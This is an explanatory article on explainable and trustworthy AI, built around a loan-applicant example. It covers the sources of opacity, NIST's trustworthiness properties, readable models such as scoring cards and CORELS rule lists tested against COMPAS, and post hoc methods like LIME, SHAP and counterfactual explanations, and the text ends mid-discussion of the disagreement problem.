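# Explainable and trustworthy AI: what is technically achievable, and why organisations may still choose opacity

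## What explanation, transparency and trustworthiness mean for an AI system

Explainable AI is research that aims to make the outputs of artificial intelligence systems intelligible to people. Trustworthy AI is a wider effort by engineers, standards bodies and regulators to make systems also accurate, secure, fair and accountable. Both matter more as banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies hand decisions to software whose rules come from data rather than from a programmer. Much of the writing on the two subjects is about whether such software is opaque because nobody can explain it or because the organisations that run it prefer not to.

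Suppose a lender turns down a woman's loan application after a computer model gives it a risk score above the lender's cut-off. She would like to know why she was turned down and what she would have to change to qualify next time. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) says that loan applicants generally have these questions, and that bank executives want to understand a credit system well enough to catch its defects.

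A financial regulator has less interest in her case than in the whole loan book. It may worry that the lender's model understates credit risk so that the lender can borrow more against the same capital, an example that appears in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), a study of how a regulator should oversee people who design prediction algorithms. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI, credit decisions included. Its headings run from testing and data governance to outside vendors, documentation and auditability. (The text has "super intelligence" where most people would write AI. The US standards agency NIST is adopting the same term under an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

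A rival lender would want the training records, the list of inputs and the numbers inside the model, because with those it could build the same product without paying for the research. The original lender could answer all the applicant's questions and still give the rival almost nothing useful.

### What is inside a model

A model, in this field, is the trained program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a risk score. A toy version shows the parts. Say the lender's model takes only two facts, the number of payments an applicant missed in the past two years and her debts as a fraction of her annual income, and computes:

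risk score = 0.4 × missed payments + 2 × (debt ÷ income)

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 2. The applicant missed three payments and owes half a year's income, so her score is 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2, and she gets no loan.

The numbers 0.4 and 2 are weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. They were learned from training data, in this case records of past loans and whether each borrower repaid, rather than chosen by anyone at the lender. The training procedure starts with arbitrary weights, compares the resulting scores with what the borrowers did, and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the scores fit the records about as well as they can.

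A neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, also multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. It does this in many layers, with another simple operation between them, and a large network has billions of weights. An engineer with access can print every weight, but few of them on their own mean anything as plain as "each missed payment adds 0.4".

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings she cannot follow. Even a simple model, such as the two-input formula, is a black box to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret.

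### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

An explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output. The applicant might be told that she was refused because she missed three payments, and that with two her score would have been 1.8 and she would have got the loan. If the refusal letter gave her postcode as the reason, that explanation would be false, because the formula doesn't use postcodes. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually computed.

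Interpretability is a property of a model rather than of any single output. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation. The two-input formula is interpretable because anyone can work through it by hand.

Transparency is about what outsiders know about the system and its maker. Li and colleagues define it as disclosing information on a system's entire lifecycle, which at the lender would include where the loan records came from, how the staff tested the model and who approved it for use. They use "explainability" more narrowly, to mean how a model makes its decision. The information may be disclosed to the public, a regulator, an auditor or the applicant.

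If a lender used a two-input formula and published nothing about it, the model would be interpretable but not transparent. If it instead used a large neural network and published every weight, that would not help an applicant understand the decision on her loan.

Definitions of these terms vary, so readers of the original documents should check them first. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision, including what the output means to the user. NIST's "interpretability" is close to what this reference calls explanation. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, a legal essay on governments' use of AI, says that there is little consensus on what algorithmic transparency means, and that a system can be transparent in the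 technical sense but opaque in the legal and political one. Its example is software that an agency licenses from a private vendor. American open-records law covers records that the agency controls, but the vendor often keeps control of the source code.

### Three sources of opacity and their remedies

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguishes three reasons why an outsider may not understand how an algorithm works: a company or state may keep it secret, the outsider may lack the training to read it, or the mathematics of machine learning at scale may not match the way people reason. Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), sorts opacity in the same way and gives a remedy for each source.

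Secrecy, or deliberate opacity, occurs when someone withholds information that they have or could produce. The lender has its two-input formula but will not show it. The applicant needs someone with the authority to examine whether the lender's reason is sound. No advance in computer science would help her. The usual reasons are that the formula is a trade secret, or that applicants who knew it would game it by changing their behaviour to obtain loans they do not merit.

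Lack of expertise is a different problem. Suppose the lender publishes the formula and a forty-page validation report, but neither the applicant nor her lawyer can understand them. More disclosure would not help them. Cofone recommends expert interpretation. He notes that the gap also affects someone less obvious, the official who is supposed to oversee the system but ends up deferring to the vendor because she cannot evaluate the vendor's claims.

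Technical opacity remains even for an expert with full access. A specialist given the lender's entire large network, including its weights and training data, still could not say exactly why this applicant scored 2.2. For this kind of opacity, Cofone proposes partial disclosure, covering the data used, the error rates and how the engineers tested the system. The lender also had some control over how opaque the system would be, because it chose what kind of model to build.

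A real lender may well present all three at once, in which case the order of the remedies matters. An expert witness cannot interpret a model until the lender discloses it, and a court order to disclose a neural network does not make it readable.

### Trusted and trustworthy

A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, because the relevant properties hold and somebody can check that they do. Trust itself is people's attitude towards the system, and it may have other causes. People may trust the lender because its app is pleasant and its letters are polite, though neither affects the scores. A fluent but unfaithful explanation of the refusal could well raise the applicant's trust while making the lender less worthy of it.

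Warren von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust and eventually for judging AI trustworthy, though he thinks it is more fruitful to improve the whole arrangement of people and institutions around the software. NIST takes a more limited view, which seems safer. It holds that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that these faults are difficult to detect in an opaque one.

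Li and colleagues observe that practitioners have traditionally treated accuracy as the main measure of a system, and that accuracy is far from enough to make a system trustworthy. NIST lists seven properties of trustworthy AI, and the right-hand column below shows how each applies to the lender.

| Property | What NIST means by it | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence that the system does its intended job and goes on doing it; accuracy and robustness both contribute | Scores match actual repayment, in a recession as well as a boom |
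| Safe | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Rarely the main worry for a credit model; central for a car or a hospital |
| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected changes, and recovers from them | Outsiders cannot steal the model or tamper with the loan records |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get suitable information about it and its outputs | The applicant learns that a model scored her, and someone answers for the result |
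| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | Staff can tell her why she was over the cut-off |
| Privacy-enhanced | Safeguards for anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data | Her financial history goes no further than it must |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Attention to equality and equity, including bias that nobody intended | Equally creditworthy applicants fare alike, whatever group they belong to |

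NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other properties, and connects accountability and transparency to all of them. It also warns that the properties can conflict. Privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a detailed explanation can expose personal data. A lender cannot maximise all seven, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. NIST says this decision depends on the values at stake in each setting.

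The list comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) and may change. NIST is revising the framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is unclear whether the fairness entry will keep its present wording.

### The dispute

Some researchers hold that the means of scrutinising AI systems largely exist and that organisations prefer not to have them used. Cofone, who teaches law at Oxford, grants that engineers often cannot say exactly why a deep network produced a specific output. But he thinks this excuses little, because a system that is "hard to explain fully" is not necessarily "impossible to scrutinise at all", and he regards deliberate secrecy as the most consequential kind of opacity. His main example is nH Predict, a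 tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to forecast how long elderly American patients would need care after an illness. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed a denial, and about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate cannot be applied to all denials. But the company had both figures and could have released them without explaining how the model worked.

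Others locate the obstacle in the technology. The OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters* describes the inner workings of deep neural networks as "often incomprehensible, even to experts", and attributes this to their many layers, their very large numbers of weights and the non-linear way they combine inputs. On this account, an organisation that wants a model that performs better has to accept one that is harder to interpret. In 2021, von Eschenbach called methods for opening the black box promising but limited in their ability to make its processes less opaque to most observers, though both the methods and the models have changed a good deal since. The concern is greatest for foundation models, the large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, such as those behind chatbots. If the technical account is right, a lender that disclosed everything it had might still leave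 the applicant without a true answer to her question, and a law that required an answer might get her a plausible one instead of a true one.

### Fully explainable, or explainable enough

Part of the disagreement arises because "explainable" has two senses. In the strict sense, a model is fully explainable if a person can follow every step from input to output and predict the model's output for any new input. The two-input formula is explainable in this sense, but large neural networks are not. In the weaker sense, a model is explainable enough for a stated purpose if the available account lets a particular person do a particular thing, to a standard fixed in advance. This weaker claim means little until someone specifies the person, the task and the standard.

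An applicant who is refused a loan needs a true statement of what to change. If the lender says she would qualify with two missed payments and the same debts, she should get the loan when she returns with that record. That statement doesn't help a regulator who suspects the lender of understating risk across thousands of loans. The regulator needs to compare predicted defaults with actual ones, which is possible even if the model is a black box. However simple the model, the evidence would still be incomplete, because the lender learns who repays only from people it lent to. It can identify loans it should have refused, but not refusals it should have approved, unless it sometimes lends to people the model would reject.

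Some purposes require far more explanation. For example, the regulator might want a guarantee that no applicant's score could ever change because she declared a different religion. The two-input formula clearly meets this requirement, since religion is not an input. For a large network that takes in the free text of an application, tests on a sample of applicants would show only that the fault had not appeared so far. A guarantee would require either a mathematical proof about the network or an understanding of it close to a full explanation. Whether a given model is explainable enough therefore depends on the purpose, even for someone who agrees with Cofone about error rates and with the OECD about inner workings.

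It matters who decides the purpose of an explanation, because a lender that sets the purpose of its own explanations could choose one that a form letter satisfies. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that accountability should consist of determining why a feature is necessary and explaining how its use serves policy goals. The Knight Institute essay objects that this standard gives developers wide discretion and leaves the public out of the discussion.

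## Models simple enough to read in full

The case that opacity is mostly a choice is strongest for decisions based on tables of data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as missed payments, age or blood pressure. Lenders, parole boards, insurers and hospitals all use such tables. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, was the first to set out the argument fully, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She holds that when the columns are meaningful in themselves, a model that a person can read from start to finish usually predicts about as well as a black box. For high-stakes decisions, she wants organisations to build the readable model instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards.

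She claims that accuracy and interpretability do not *necessarily* trade off, not that the two kinds of model are always equally accurate. She reports that in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had yet to find a high-stakes decision that needed a black box. If she is right about lending, a lender with an unreadable model could have used a readable one with little loss of accuracy.

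### Scoring cards and rule lists

A scoring card adds up a few whole-number points. Here is one the lender might use, with invented numbers. It is filled in for the applicant who missed three payments and owes half a year's income. She has not applied for other credit lately and has had a bank account for twelve years.

| Fact about the applicant | Points | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missed at least one payment in the past two years | +1 | +1 |
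| 2. Missed three or more payments in the past two years | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Debts are 40% or more of annual income | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Applied for other credit in the past six months | +1 | 0 |
| 5. Has had a bank account for ten years or more | −1 | −1 |
| **Score** | | **2** |

A formula turns the score into a risk of default, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), which the lender can print as a second table:

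| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

She can calculate by hand that her risk is 26.9%. If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, she gets no loan. She can also work out by hand that she would score 1 and qualify with two missed payments instead of three, or with debts below 40% of her income.

Criminologists and doctors have drawn up such cards by hand for about a century. In 1928 Ernest Burgess gave offenders points towards a prediction of parole violation for being, among other things, a "ne'er do well". A modern card looks the same, but an algorithm picks the lines and the points from data. RiskSLIM, an algorithm from Rudin's group, allows each possible line a whole number of points between −10 and 10, and looks for the card that minimises

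average log loss + λ × (number of lines with non-zero points)

Log loss penalises bad probability estimates. It is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened, and it rises steeply as that probability approaches zero. The constant λ is a fixed penalty for each line on the card, so a line stays only if it reduces the log loss by more than λ.

Trying every possible card to find the best one is impractical, because twenty candidate lines allow 21^20 cards, or about 3 × 10^26. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is quicker, but Rudin says it tends to lose accuracy. One of her collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand. RiskSLIM can rule out large groups of cards at once, and it finds the best card, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of variables is moderate.

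A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built an algorithm called CORELS that finds the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects mistakes on at least 1% of the cases. CORELS starts from an empty list and adds one rule at a time, tracking the best total so far. Suppose the best complete list has R = 0.36, and a partial list of two rules has already misclassified 35% of all cases. Its total can't fall below 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, because the first matching rule decides each case and later rules can't correct those mistakes. CORELS therefore discards that partial list and every longer list that begins with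 it. When no candidates remain, the best list found provably has the lowest possible total on the training data, given λ and the conditions that the rules may use.

The proof is useful in the dispute about opacity. If an older method produced a poor rule list, nobody could tell whether rule lists were unsuited to the problem or the method had missed a good one. If CORELS produces a poor list, the proof shows that it did not miss a good one, at least for the training data.

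### COMPAS and a three-rule substitute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 facts about a person, and the company that sells it keeps secret how the tool weighs them.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge who had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores sent him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not examine how the tool had calculated the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in State v. Loomis (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers used in the assessment, which came from him or from public records, and that he and the judge had received the same copy of it. That copy did not show how the tool weighted the answers. The court also ruled that a score may not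 determine a sentence, and that reports containing one must warn judges, among other things, that the company treats its method as a trade secret.

Checking the answers is a partial safeguard. Rudin points out that if typists get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. A defendant who finds a mistake on his form still cannot tell whether it changed his score.

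Angelino and colleagues asked whether a readable model could do the same job. They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected for its own investigation of COMPAS, and CORELS returned this list for arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
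3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

They measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the list on nine tenths of the records, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every tenth had been tested. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by nearly two points from one test to the next, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. On these data, at least, the other 130-odd facts did not improve accuracy.

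Matching COMPAS is a low bar, since both models are wrong about a third of the time. Both also have higher false positive rates for Black people, meaning they more often predict an arrest that doesn't happen. Readability didn't fix either problem, but it lets a defence lawyer see that her client counts as high risk because he is nineteen and male, and argue about whether that is acceptable.

ProPublica fitted its own simple model to COMPAS scores and accused the tool of racial bias. Rudin thinks the inference was faulty, because COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Nobody outside the company can settle the question. Rudin also notes that experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests anyone could follow the model if the company published it, which would make its opacity entirely deliberate.

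### Additive models

Cards and short rule lists are coarse. The lender's card treats debts of 39% and 41% of income differently, and debts of 41% and 90% the same. An additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here y is the outcome, and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as default is the probability that it happens. Each x is an input, and each f is a curve that converts one input into a contribution. b₀ is the starting value before any contributions are added. The function g converts a probability p to a scale where contributions can be added, usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

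Suppose the lender's model starts at −2.5. The applicant's three missed payments contribute 1.1, her debts 0.6 and her old bank account −0.2. The total is −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1) = 26.9%. The lender can print each curve and mark where she falls on it. A scoring card is the special case in which every curve is a set of steps with whole-number heights.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is the additive model that researchers compare most often with black boxes. It builds each curve from many small decision trees, each using a single input, and it takes the inputs in turn so that it doesn't attribute one input's effect to another. It then adds a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs, because the effect of one input can depend on another. High debts, for example, may matter more for someone who has just missed a payment. Each pair appears as a coloured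 grid instead of a curve, and the prediction is still a sum.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM on a national American health survey to pick out respondents who had had a heart attack. With the same cut-off for everyone, it identified 89.0% of the men who had had one but only 75.4% of the women. The model's charts showed that sex affected the predictions mainly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Over repeated runs, the gap between men and women averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it to 4.3 points, and also adjusting the starting value for each sex reduced it to 1.0. Separate cut-offs for men and women did about as well, and they worked equally well on a black box. The researchers therefore didn't need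 a readable model to close the gap, although it helped them see where the gap came from.

Additive models also stop being readable if they grow too large. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, calls them highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". The heart-attack model had 37 inputs, plus terms for pairs of inputs. A patient could check every contribution to her own score, but no one could keep all the charts in mind.

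### Why a simple, accurate model is likely to exist

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain how a handful of rules could match a model with thousands of parts. For a given dataset, this is the set of all models whose error is within some small margin of the best achievable. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose the lender's best model gets 20% of 10,000 past loans wrong. Chance alone would move that figure by about 0.4 points from one sample of loans to another, so a model with an error of 20.3% may be just as good. A vast number of models may fall in that range, and they can differ greatly in form. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simple one could approximate closely enough to fall in that range too. As evidence that such sets are often large, she cites how often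 quite different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data.

This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not prove that one exists. She presents it as a suspicion, and a large set could contain only complicated models. The only way to find out for a particular dataset is to search, as CORELS and RiskSLIM do.

Two models with the same overall error can disagree about the same applicant, so a lender may unknowingly decide her case when it chooses between them. The lender can't say that accuracy forced that choice.

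### How large the accuracy gap is

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that instructed entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data, though she gives no figures and was writing about her own team's success.

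Other early evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference might still matter a good deal to a lender.

The heart-attack study is the clearest recent example of a readable model performing about as well as a black box. Bin Tareaf and colleagues scored ten models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The EBM scored 0.8430, the best boosted-tree model (a black box that adds up many decision trees) 0.8439 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference under 0.005 would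 not matter. The choice of inputs had a much larger effect. Removing two columns, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's score by about 0.05. Those columns were of little use for screening because they tend to be filled in after the patient is known to be ill.

That is one dataset, and wider comparisons are less favourable to the readable models, though they don't all agree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of additive models, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), as strong evidence against the trade-off. The 2026 study itself compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best for yes-or-no outcomes, so a lender should try several before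 concluding that readable models don't work on its data.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen kinds of model on 51 datasets hand-picked from 1,053. It uses a measure called improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets, so lower is better. The EBM scored 14.4%, against 8.3% for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, and 6.4% for RealMLP, a neural network. This means the EBM's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's, so where LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.80, the EBM would have had about 0.786. The gap is small but fairly consistent, since the two models' ratings imply that LightGBM would win on about four datasets in five. These results do not support the claim in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) that the EBM is state of the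 art for tables.

The black boxes have improved since. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has learned from a huge number of mostly artificial tables. The lender gives it the whole table of past loans and the new applicant's details, and it predicts her outcome without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 TabArena rankings, in which foundation models take all top ten places. On the 98 yes-or-no and category tasks of BeyondArena, a newer and more varied collection, the best foundation model had an improvability of 9.7%, against 20.6% for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, and 31.0% for linear models, the simplest readable kind. Many of these reports come from companies that sell or develop the models, but they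 consistently find that foundation models perform better.

So Rudin's statement that there is "often no significant difference" still holds for some datasets, but it is too strong as a general rule in 2026. A lender that insists on a readable model can expect to lose a little accuracy compared with boosted trees, and probably more compared with the newest foundation models.

Her best reply is that benchmarks keep the data fixed. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the records and dropped false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models without reworking the inputs, and that reworking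 them could change the ranking. It could also help the black boxes, and no large benchmark has measured which kind of model would gain more.

### Images, speech and free text

Rudin's claim depends on data whose columns each mean something, and the individual pixels of a photograph don't. A single pixel can't show whether the picture contains a tumour, and shifting the tumour a centimetre to the left would change thousands of them. A curve for each pixel would be useless, as would a rule list over pixels. The same is true of single moments in a sound recording. A lender could have staff turn the free-text part of an application into tick-boxes, but it would lose any information the boxes left out.

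Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images, and proposes making them partly readable. Her group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, such a network compares the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and bases its answer on the sum of the similarities. She reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can follow the last step but not the earlier ones. Building readable language models is even harder.

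### Small gaps at high stakes

Critics can use one of Rudin's own premises against her. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, warns that when the stakes are high, a single wrong prediction in either direction may be unacceptable. If so, even small gaps in accuracy matter. For a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year, a gap of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions, and in cancer screening the same gap could lead to deaths. The OECD essay takes the opposite view, that when the consequences are serious, a marginal loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for a large gain in comprehensibility.

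Part of the answer is that accuracy on clean test records overstates accuracy in use. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge. A judge has to account for that herself, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A readable model would show her what was missing. This argument is good for courtrooms, where a person makes the final decision with other facts available, but weaker for a lender that approves loans automatically.

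The accuracy gap differs from one dataset to the next, so neither side can settle the matter in general. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well, though she concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies out of useful work. Her milder proposal seems more practical. It would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same problem. The lender would then have to state how many more bad loans it would make using the scoring card, and a regulator could judge whether the difference justified using a model the applicant cannot read.

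## Explanations added to a black-box model after the fact

A lender that uses a black box must still give a rejected applicant a reason. It usually does this with a post hoc explanation, in which a second program tries different inputs on the model and uses the results to account for one output. The lender keeps whatever accuracy the black box has, and many of these programs work on any kind of model, including one from a vendor who won't disclose its weights. But because the explanation is calculated separately, it may not reflect how the model produced the output.

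Take a lender whose model combines an applicant's debts and missed payments in some way that outsiders can't see. To find out how much her debts matter, the program needs to know what the model would predict without them. Most models can't run with a blank, so the program fills it with a substitute value. Suppose the substitutes come from a typical borrower, who has small debts and no missed payments. Four runs of the model then give these predictions:

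| What the model knows about her | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.2 |
| Her debts only | 0.4 |
| Her missed payments only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

This lender refuses anyone above 0.5, so she gets no loan.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. They called the method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works as follows:

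1. Describe the case in parts that a person understands, such as the words in a text or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many variations of the case, perhaps 5,000, by removing parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every variation.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear model, with only a few terms, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

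The fit in the last step minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a variation, f(z) is the black box's output for it, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the weight.

The applicant's case has only four variations. If her full record has weight 1, a record with one fact removed has weight ½, and the record with both removed has weight ¼, the best fit is 0.07 + 0.40 for her debts + 0.30 for her missed payments. With equal weights, the coefficients for debts and missed payments would be 0.35 and 0.25. With nearly all the weight close to her own record, they would approach 0.50 and 0.40. The explanation therefore depends on which records count as "near" hers, and nothing about the loan determines that choice.

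LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors examined a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on test cases. The explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, 99% of them atheist. The classifier had learned a quirk of the archive that could not be detected from its test accuracy.

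They also acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the black box is far from linear even close to the case. The program can at least measure how well its simple model fits and report the result. In the lender's example, the fitted model gives the applicant a risk of 0.77 instead of 0.80.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a popular explanation method on them, called SHAP. It treats the features (the model's inputs) as the participants and the prediction as the proceeds. The program reveals the features to the model one at a time, notes how much each changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order. For feature i, the result is

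φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only those features. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two features there are two orders, so each fraction is ½. If the model learns of the applicant's debts first, they raise the risk from 0.2 to 0.4. If it learns of them second, they raise it from 0.3 to 0.8. So

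- debts: ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.35
- missed payments: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.25

These add up to 0.6, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature get no credit, and that a feature's credit not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties. The LIME coefficients of 0.40 and 0.30 lack local accuracy because they add up to 0.70.

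Two lenders' models can give the applicant the same Shapley values even when she needs different advice from each lender. In the first lender's model, her debts alone add 0.2 to the risk and her missed payments alone add 0.1. Having both problems adds another 0.3, which the Shapley formula splits equally between them, giving values of 0.35 and 0.25. A second lender's model predicts a risk of 0.2 with neither problem, 0.55 with only her debts, 0.45 with only her missed payments and 0.8 with both. This model has no interaction between the two problems, yet the Shapley values are the same. If her missed payments dropped off her record, the first lender would put her risk at 0.4 and approve her, but the second would put it at 0.55 and refuse her again.

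Shapley values also depend on how the program replaces the features it leaves out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and that for Shapley values the treatment of absent features is often the most important one. One option is to take the missing figures from other borrowers at random, which may create unrealistic applicants, such as one with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The other is to take them only from people who resemble the applicant in the features already known. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can credit a feature that the model never uses. If postcode revealed exactly how many payments people had missed, it would receive half the credit for missed payments. The two options are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent of one another, which debts and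 missed payments surely aren't.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank refuses a man who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got the loan if he earned £45,000. The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change to his record that produces the result he wants. Put as a search, the program looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

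distance(x, x′), provided that the model approves x′

where x is his actual record.

The program needs only the model's outputs. Suppose the hidden model is the original two-input formula, which gave the applicant 2.2 against a cut-off of 2. By trying altered records, the program would find that she qualifies with two missed payments instead of three, or with debts of 40% of her income instead of 50%. Which change is smaller depends on how much debt one treats as equivalent to a missed payment. Wachter and her co-authors leave the measure of distance open, and think that several varied counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single closest one. They also want the choice to reflect what she can change. She could reach 40% by paying off some debt or earning 25% more, but she can only wait for a missed payment to fall outside the two-year window.

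A counterfactual describes the model and may describe the world poorly. Paying off her debts would lower her score even if it made her no more likely to repay the next loan. The counterfactual also holds only while the lender keeps the same model. But anyone with access to the model can check the counterfactual by entering the altered record, whereas no single test would confirm that her debts "contributed 0.35".

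### The disagreement problem

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its part in the prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another.

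The interviewees wanted the methods to agree on which features came top, in what order and in which direction, but didn't expect the raw numbers to match. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The right-hand column applies them to two invented explanations. Method A ranks the applicant's missed payments first (raising her risk), her debts second (raising it) and the age of her bank account third (lowering it). Method B ranks missed payments first, the age of her bank account second and debts third, with all three raising her risk.

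| Measure | What it captures | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features found in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share found at the same position in both | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share with the same direction in both | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | How closely the two orders match, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
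| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

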